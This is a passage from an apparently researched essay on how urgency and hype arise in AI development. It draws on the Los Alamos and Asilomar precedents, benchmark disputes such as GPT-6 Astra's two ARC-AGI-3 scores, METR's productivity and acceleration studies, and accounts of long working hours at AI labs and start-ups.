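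In a comment on Temple University Press's page for *Engineering Culture* (2006), the sociologist W. Richard Scott notes that the pressure affected employees even though they often knew the company was manipulating them. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, says Tech got the most out of its people "while breaking their lives in the process", but the hosts found it hard to decide whether normative control is always bad. In principle, a company could use it to make engineers proud of finding faults and delaying a launch.

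In *Venture Labor* (2012), Gina Neff asked why ordinary employees in New York's internet industry accepted risks that usually belong to founders and investors. The book follows workers through the boom of the late 1990s and the crash that began in 2000. Greed for stock options was only part of her answer. Secure careers had been getting scarcer for decades, so a risky job no longer looked much worse than a supposedly safe one. People also thought they could manage the risk by choosing the right company, learning new skills and meeting the right people at parties. When companies failed, many workers blamed their own choices, even though the whole industry was collapsing.

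Neff's explanation is useful because it doesn't require anyone to be fooled. A young programmer in 1999 could know that most start-ups fail and still reasonably join one. But the risks that Neff, Kidder and Kunda describe fell mostly on the workers and their families. Someone at an AI company who accepts a risk of catastrophe also accepts it for people who never agreed to it.

### Los Alamos after Germany's defeat

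Many of the scientists who came to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico from 1943 were in a hurry because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had strong evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed up the bomb than between the German surrender and the bomb's use on Japan.

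Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his real reasons with his colleagues, so they knew he was going home but did not hear his objections to the work.

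In a 1985 essay, Rotblat listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying on the Manhattan Project. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were correct. These scientists wanted to wait for the test before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide.

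Rotblat was judging people who had stayed, but some of them gave similar accounts. Richard Feynman said decades later that he had joined because of the German threat and never reconsidered once it was gone. Robert Wilson, who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos on the bomb's consequences, recalled that leaving hadn't occurred to him. Memories from so long afterwards may include some hindsight. The war with Japan was also a real reason to continue, because it was killing enormous numbers of people and nobody knew when it would end.

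Dissent was more open in Chicago, where another laboratory of the bomb project had finished most of its urgent work. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues there signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, who consulted Oppenheimer and decided not to circulate it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman didn't see it before the bombing.

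Chicago's scientists may have been more willing to object than those at Los Alamos partly because they had more time to think. People at Los Alamos were preparing a test for mid-July, and each of them had a specific problem to solve before then. But workload can't explain everything, because the Chicago laboratory also had different leaders and a longer tradition of discussing the bomb's political effects.

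Oppenheimer gave his best-known explanation in 1954, at a government hearing on his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951, though he added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. He was also defending himself against suspicions of disloyalty, and an irresistible technical idea was a fairly safe reason to give. Still, his explanation fits what Rotblat heard from his colleagues and what Kidder's engineer said about the thrill of seeing his design work.

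### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other research using the new technique could continue. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it.

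Seven months later, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

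Several circumstances made stopping easier. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and they depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, who co-invented the technique, supplied other researchers with the ring of DNA it required and asked them to promise not to use the DNA for certain risky experiments. Most of the scientists relied on public grants. Someone might miss a discovery because of a delay of a few months, but the delay wouldn't bankrupt a company or lose a war. The researchers also had a selfish reason for caution, since politicians might impose stricter rules if the researchers did nothing.

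Commercial interest was small but already present. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had invented it with Cohen and signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Within a year of the new rules taking effect, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

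Some critics of Asilomar say that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly and then put themselves in charge of it. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, and the public had almost no say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and paused the riskier work for several months.

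James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the fears were baseless. The NIH did relax its guidelines from the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and starting to collect it was worth a seven-month delay. The complaint about narrowness is harder to answer, because the scientists had shown that they could pause to make their experiments safer but had hardly discussed whether society wanted the technology.

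### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

All four cases are useful for suggesting what to look for, but they became famous because something dramatic happened, so they are not evidence of how often communities in a hurry behave recklessly or carefully. They are also little help in understanding how a working safety rule gradually weakens. The Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986 is a better case for that.

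The example of Los Alamos is a reason to ask people at AI companies in advance what would make them stop. Someone who says they are building AI because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first should be able to say what they would do if that rival fell far behind. AI workers are freer to act on their answers than Rotblat was, because they can usually resign and explain why in public, although contracts and friendships may discourage them.

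The earlier AI booms are a reason to check what customers pay for after the first year, when they know the cost of maintenance. They don't show whether today's AI will live up to its promises, because expert systems failed for reasons specific to them. Unlike an expert system, a language model doesn't need a team of people to write its rules by hand. It may be expensive to run or check, but only current evidence can show that.

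Asilomar is the hardest case to apply to AI. One of its conditions partly holds, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But one of them could lose its lead during a seven-month delay, and its investors have put in billions. In 2008, Berg wrote that scientists from public institutions should deal with the risks of a new technology as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Companies had already dominated frontier AI research for years by the time of the 2026 efforts to slow it.

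## How can hype be told apart from an accurate report of fast progress?

Excitement is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Herbert Simon's chess prediction was off by thirty years, while the physicists at Los Alamos were right to expect that their bomb would work. It is better to check a claim against something its author doesn't control, such as a timed measurement, someone else's test or a deadline that has already passed.

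### The case that insiders exaggerate

AI companies decide which model to show, which tests to run and which results to publish. Good results help them raise money, hire people and win customers. Even if nobody lies, it takes unusual discipline not to pick the flattering numbers.

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that researchers produce much of the hype themselves. They test a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, and then describe a high score as "reasoning" or "language understanding". The system may do much worse outside the laboratory. For example, a tool that detects disease in one hospital's scans may fail on another hospital's. Some hype has also come from cheating. The Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and used the results in its marketing.

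Self-driving cars are probably the best precedent for sceptics. In 2015, Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem, and two years later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was possible "right now". Working prototypes did exist, but building a car that can handle all roads is much harder than building one that can handle most.

Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about how they address hype, explain technical work and cope with pressure to publish. The paper describes practices that include writing as a way of learning, making videos and posting on social media. A researcher can use a video to correct an inflated claim, but video and social media platforms also reward people who make such claims. The interviews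 can't show how often the researchers' own papers overclaim. Many of the UK specialists whom Galanos interviewed, however, admitted to exaggerating slightly for funding.

### The case that outsiders underestimate

Thais's paper also illustrates the opposite mistake. In 2024, she described language models as "perhaps of limited practical utility". By 2026, more than 70% of software developers reported using AI every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Daily use doesn't prove that a tool helps, but it would be surprising for so many developers to use AI every day if it had little practical use.

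Her definition of hype is part of the trouble because it covers any claim without rigorous empirical or theoretical support. That would include every forecast about a model nobody has built yet. Someone who dismissed all those forecasts would have been wrong about AI repeatedly since 2022.

Outsiders also see less of the progress, because they judge AI by the models they can use, often cheap or old ones, while AI companies' staff work with stronger models that the public may not get for months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in 2026 that most people were debating whether AI had reached a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were debating how fast it was improving. He thought it was too early to say whether a new acceleration had begun.

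Public data gave some support to Silicon Valley's claims of faster progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability. It linked the speedup to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check.

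### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median among the people who completed each level. A model that wins only after hundreds of aimless moves therefore scores badly.

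On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the **harness**, the software that sends the model the game, manages its memory and passes on its moves.

- The **Standard harness**, which produced 62.7%, gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model must choose which notes to carry forward as it plays.
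- The **Provider Adapter harness**, which produced 99.9%, uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. With the two memory features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but it gave a specific cause that other people could check, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

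Another of ARC Prize's results supports OpenAI's complaint. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning to lose writes more of its thinking in the notes it keeps. That is a guess, but the pattern suggests that the Standard harness partly measures note-taking. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

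Both figures are accurate. The 62.7% allows a fair comparison with other models, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the features its maker built for it. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a huge jump, but the misleading one exaggerated it.

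OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it has almost nothing left to gain on it. According to TNW, OpenAI also used the score to declare that the age of AGI had begun. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize's restraint is more credible because it also reported that one of its own predictions had failed. It had expected AI to need more actions than people even when the AI solved a game, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

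Other results suggest that the improvement was uneven. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, at first gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. Astra's near-perfect score was also not unique, since a rival model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

Journalists at Fortune found that OpenAI had also changed five figures in its announcement after publication. One was Astra's rate of made-up answers, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to say what changed. That requirement would help whether the changes came from benchmaxxing or from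 routine late updates.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Benchmarks measure models, so they don't show whether AI speeds up people's work. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is a good reason not to find out by asking them. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the software projects in the study for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Otherwise, they would probably have used AI mostly where they expected it to help.

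Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial covered a few programmers using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew extremely well, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. The more lasting result is that they were wrong about whether AI had measurably helped or hurt, even though they had done the work themselves hours or days earlier.

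METR (2025) later gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. This suggests one way coding benchmarks can mislead, since most rely on automatic tests.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported difficulty repeating the trial because many more developers were refusing to work without AI. The developers AI helps most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

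Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) has run its own survey, but warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models, objecting to the sample and the framing, among other things.

### More code and more finished work

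A study by He and colleagues followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The study covered 802 developers and almost 200,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

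The company came close to its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. Under the strictest controls, the gain was about 50% rather than 100%. Longer working hours explain little of the gain. The additional changes were also larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

However, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The company did not have to undo or fix changes more often than before, though some problems may take longer to appear. The study also describes the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much AI its engineers could use.

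This result conflicts less with METR's trial than it seems to. The developers had newer tools and months of practice. There was also hardly any gain in the company's old code, and the programmers in METR's trial were working on mature projects.

A merged change may not lead to a useful product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Downloads may be too harsh a measure, because users don't gain time when developers write more software. But when a company is said to write far more code than before, it is worth asking what it has released.

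Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. He still calculated that researchers' total output had more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and that assumption is hard to check.

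### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure a whole company's progress from inside. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw test results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

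METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This is a statement about the speed of improvement. It doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that AI does half of the research. It also differs from the staff's own estimates of their productivity. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a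 company speeds up less than each person in it does.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the September system card, a technical and safety document, for Claude Opus 5.5. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. The September figure is compatible with METR's because it was a minimum, while METR's was a central estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models.

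In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its definition counted only AI's effect, while METR's 1.9 includes acceleration from any cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report was less definite than the public one and called it plausible that the acceleration factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration.

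People usually suspect AI companies of doing the opposite. Anthropic had a reason to boast, because it was about to sell shares to the public, but it also had a reason to be modest, because it was close to one of its own safety limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

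The exact number is doubtful for several reasons. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks. Progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and improvement on those may overstate general improvement.

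Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map. He may be right, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR. The report is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that the pace doubled or that AI was the cause.

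### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, how AI would score on several tests by 2025. Both groups were too cautious. Across four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold in July of that year. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

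The specialists who made predictions about METR's trial erred in the other direction, expecting AI to save programmers far more time than it did. These are only two cases, but they suggest that people may underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate how soon that ability will help anyone at work.

Some well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that made many readers feel short of time, describes AI automating AI research within a few years. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as they expected, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, since the authors were grading the events of 2025 and he was looking at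 one company's research in late 2026.

In 2020, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the first general AI system to be decades away. By late 2024, they gave even odds of one by 2031, but by July 2026 their median date had slipped to October 2032. The system must also have physical skills, such as assembling a complicated model car, to meet the question's criteria, so slow progress in robotics can push the date back even while AI improves quickly at programming.

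### Tests a reader can use

The Astra scores show why like-for-like measurement should come first. Before comparing two numbers, a reader can check that the task, harness, scoring and number of attempts were the same. For a claim such as "twice as fast", the reader also needs to know what is getting faster and what period it is being compared with. If a company will not give these details, its figure is closer to advertising than to measurement.

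A report of fast progress is more credible when parties with opposed interests agree on it. OpenAI wanted Astra to look strong, and ARC Prize had little to gain from a model solving its newest benchmark within months, yet both agreed that the model had made a major advance. METR and Anthropic are a weaker example because METR depends on Anthropic for access, but METR did publish the conclusion that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. MacKenzie's certainty trough is a reason to ask the people who run the tests as well as the executives who announce the results.

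The third test is whether **the claim could be proved wrong**. Nothing could disprove "AI will transform science" or "this is all hype". OpenAI could be shown to have missed its March 2028 goal, provided that outsiders judge the result. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. If that analysis used METR's definition and the same models, it could show that METR's estimate is wrong. A sceptic can also make a testable claim by naming a useful task that AI will still be unable to do in a year.

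## How is urgency produced in the daily work of AI labs and start-ups?

People at AI companies work late partly because they believe AI is improving quickly, but that belief isn't enough on its own. They also have launch dates, colleagues who are still at their desks, and shares that could make them rich. These pressures would push them to hurry even if their beliefs about AI were wrong. First-hand accounts describe the pressures well but are less helpful for working out which matter most.

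### Seven weeks at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left a little over a year later. His essay *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) is one of the most detailed signed accounts of work at a frontier lab. The company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his first year, and by the end of it he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

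In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks on its own, during 2025. By February, employees had several working prototypes, other companies' coding tools were taking off, and the team felt pressure to launch. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. About 17 people built the agent, Codex, within seven weeks of writing its first line of code. Most nights French-Owen was up until 11 or midnight. His newborn woke him at 5:30, he was on his way back to the office at 7, and he worked most weekends. The night before the launch, five team members stayed until 4 a.m. and returned for the announcement at 8.

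He writes that nobody on the team needed much direction, and he remembers the sprint as a highlight of his career. This resembles the "signing up" at Data General, where engineers felt bound by a promise they had made freely. OpenAI had also removed many of the usual causes of delay. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and when the Codex team needed more engineers to meet its deadline, two arrived the next day.

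French-Owen liked OpenAI and thought he might return, so he may have remembered the sprint favorably. He also warns that work there varies by team, with some sprinting constantly and others watching over long training runs or working at a steadier pace. The Codex launch was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade, which suggests that those seven weeks were unusual even for him.

### Ninety-hour weeks and 996

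Other people describe similar hours less fondly. Current and former employees told the BBC in 2026 that major pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, with regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Workers at Meta said managers moved them onto AI teams with little warning, which they called being "drafted", and one said anyone who refused had to quit. These people were hurrying at least partly because they feared for their jobs.

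Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Several researchers compared their situation to war.

The **996** schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, comes from China's technology industry and is now fashionable among start-ups. Some employers have made it mandatory or used it to filter applicants, according to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reports that one start-up, Sonatic, advertised a job requiring on-site work seven days a week, with free housing and a subscription to a dating service. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, thought that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming the norm across AI start-ups.

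Nearly all of these numbers are people's own estimates, so they deserve some suspicion. In 2011, the sociologist John Robinson and colleagues compared Americans' estimates of their working hours with their time diaries, and found that people who claimed more than 75 hours a week typically overestimated by about 25 hours. Axios cites one measure that doesn't rely on memory. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, saw a jump in weekend takeout orders in San Francisco in 2025. The orders suggest that people were working on weekends, but don't show for how long.

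It is also unclear how much the extra hours achieve. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025). The economist John Pencavel found in 2014 that British munitions workers in the First World War produced hardly more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one. Designing experiments is very different from filling shells, though tired researchers can still make expensive mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of an AI lab.

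Fortune (2026) also reports that some of the bosses want to compete with China, especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model on a par with leading American ones. But China ruled mandatory 996 illegal in 2021, and Fortune reports that the staff of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, work no overtime and have no performance targets. If that is accurate, some Americans are copying a schedule that DeepSeek doesn't use.

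### Rivals' release dates

French-Owen writes that he and his colleagues closely watched Meta, Google and Anthropic. Launch dates suggest that others do too. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The dates alone can't prove that anyone chose them to upstage a rival, but companies also issue internal "code red" alerts when a competitor gets ahead.

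An engineer can ask for another week when a manager sets the deadline, but a deadline set by a rival's launch is hard to argue with because nobody inside the company can ask the competitor to wait. Finishing early brings little rest, because the next rival's launch starts the hurry again.

Working hours rise and fall with releases, which is the clearest sign that urgency affects them. The former OpenAI employee who used to work 70-hour weeks moved to another AI start-up, where the normal week was 50 to 60 hours, except during sprints before a release.

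### Living with colleagues

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2023) described hacker houses in San Francisco's Hayes Valley that required residents to take part in person. Mission Local interviewed founders in the city later that year. Dos Bahá, who was building a storytelling platform, rented three small hacker houses for his company. He worked 60 to 70 hours a week and had little time for his wife and two-year-old daughter. Briar Smith, an engineer at AI start-ups, compared the city to a pressure cooker. He said everyone was working so much that he never fully relaxed, even when resting.

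A founder in a hacker house may come home to a colleague still coding at the kitchen table, which makes going to bed feel like falling behind. Most people don't face this pressure at home because they live with somebody who doesn't care about their deadline.

However, people who already want to work all the time are more likely to move into such a house. A resident quoted in Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* compares group houses to planets whose gravity selects for a particular community. To separate selection from influence, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they moved in. Social life can also compete with work. Mission Local reports that Jake McLain, another founder, had stopped going to social events because he had no time, though he still went to AI events to get feedback on what he had built.

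### Counting output

French-Owen reports that Codex generated 630,000 public pull requests in the 53 days after its launch. He divides this by the number of engineers who built it, gets about 78,000 each, and doubts that he has ever worked on anything with so much impact. The number shows that people used Codex heavily, though not how much of the code was good. It went up every day, which must have been exciting to watch.

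Managers can turn such counts into targets. The software company that He and colleagues studied wanted its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. In April 2025, Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that performance reviews would include questions about their use of AI. There is less public evidence that frontier labs rank their own employees this way.

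AI tools can also increase the workload without a target. Fortune (2026) reports that Berkeley researchers studied a technology firm for eight months and held 40 in-depth interviews there. Employees who used AI took on more work and a wider range of it, though nobody had forced them to use the tools. AI made it easy to begin a task, so some people started prompting it during their breaks. The study covers only one firm, and interviews can't measure how much of the extra work AI caused. Still, it helps explain why a tool that saves time doesn't necessarily shorten the working day. OpenAI encouraged other companies in 2026 to try a four-day week, but the former employee who spoke to the BBC said that OpenAI had not tried one while they were there.

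The sociologist Judy Wajcman offers a deeper explanation in *The Digital Architecture of Time Management* (2019), which draws on interviews with Silicon Valley engineers about digital calendars. She found that they treated time as a quantity that software could help people fill more efficiently, like cells in a spreadsheet. On a calendar, an hour of play with a child takes up as much room as an hour-long meeting. Someone who thinks about time this way will probably use a saved hour for another task.

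Wajcman's argument could explain why testing a model can look like wasted time, though she wasn't studying AI labs, so applying it to them is a guess. If another two weeks of tests would delay a launch by two weeks, everyone can see that delay on the calendar, but not the problem the tests might find.

### Shares and scarce researchers

Top AI researchers are among the most sought-after workers, and people in such demand can often negotiate shorter hours. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* reports that competition for these researchers accelerated in 2025 when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began courting rivals' staff. Some researchers have become multimillionaires, but several said they had no time to enjoy the money.

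The way companies pay workers may contribute to the urgency. Technology companies often hand over promised shares gradually, commonly over four years, so people who leave early give some up. The shares are also worth more if the company succeeds. Some young workers want to own a stake before AI creates the permanent underclass they fear. Workers can respond to these incentives and still understand the risk, as Neff found in the dot-com boom.

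Scientific ambition might explain why someone who is already rich would work 90 hours a week, since money doesn't. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told the Journal that he and his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". He also called AI the most interesting scientific question in the world. If he is right about the next two years, taking a holiday now would mean giving up far more scientific progress than taking one later.

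Smith said that start-up founders have to hit targets to raise their next round of money. Some investors also campaign for long hours. Harry Stebbings, who founded the investment fund 20VC, wrote on LinkedIn that working seven days a week was "the required velocity to win right now". An investor with shares in 50 start-ups can do very well even if 49 of the teams exhaust themselves and fail, while each founder has only one company, so investors who advise founders to take more risk have less to lose if a company fails.

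### Social media as a scoreboard

Smith once worked 60 hours a week for months and still knew he was behind other people, because he watched their tweets. Founders tend to post about launches and late nights and rarely about days off, so anyone who compares an ordinary week with these posts will feel slow.

Whole companies do something similar. A friend of French-Owen joked that OpenAI "runs on twitter vibes". If a post about the company went viral, somebody there would probably read and consider it. Some Twitter users ran programs to spot OpenAI's new features before the company announced them.

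Long hours have also become a status symbol. Axios reports that researchers joke about "002", which means working from midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at weekends. In Fortune (2025), the founder Andrew Filev notes that 100-hour weeks are self-reported. People are likely to exaggerate their hours when long hours win admiration.

Researchers can also follow each other's progress inside a company. Batson no longer had time for social media, but Olson and Bobrowsky write that he got a similar "dopamine hit" from Anthropic's internal message channels, which were full of colleagues' theories and experiments.

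### Chants and hackathons

In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim described **collective effervescence**, the excitement that people create in one another when they gather and act together. He argued that Aboriginal Australians felt this excitement at their ceremonies and attributed it to their clan's sacred emblem, although it came from the gathering. Durkheim never visited Australia, and anthropologists have since rejected much of what he wrote about it, but the experience he described is familiar to anyone who has been in a singing crowd.

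The American sociologist Randall Collins turned the idea into a general model in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004). An **interaction ritual** needs people in the same place, a boundary that keeps outsiders out, a common focus of attention and a shared mood. As people fall into the same rhythm, their attention and mood strengthen each other. They leave with a sense of belonging and what Collins calls emotional energy, meaning confidence and enthusiasm. They also acquire symbols of the group and get angry when somebody disrespects those symbols. The energy fades, so people look for another gathering to restore it.

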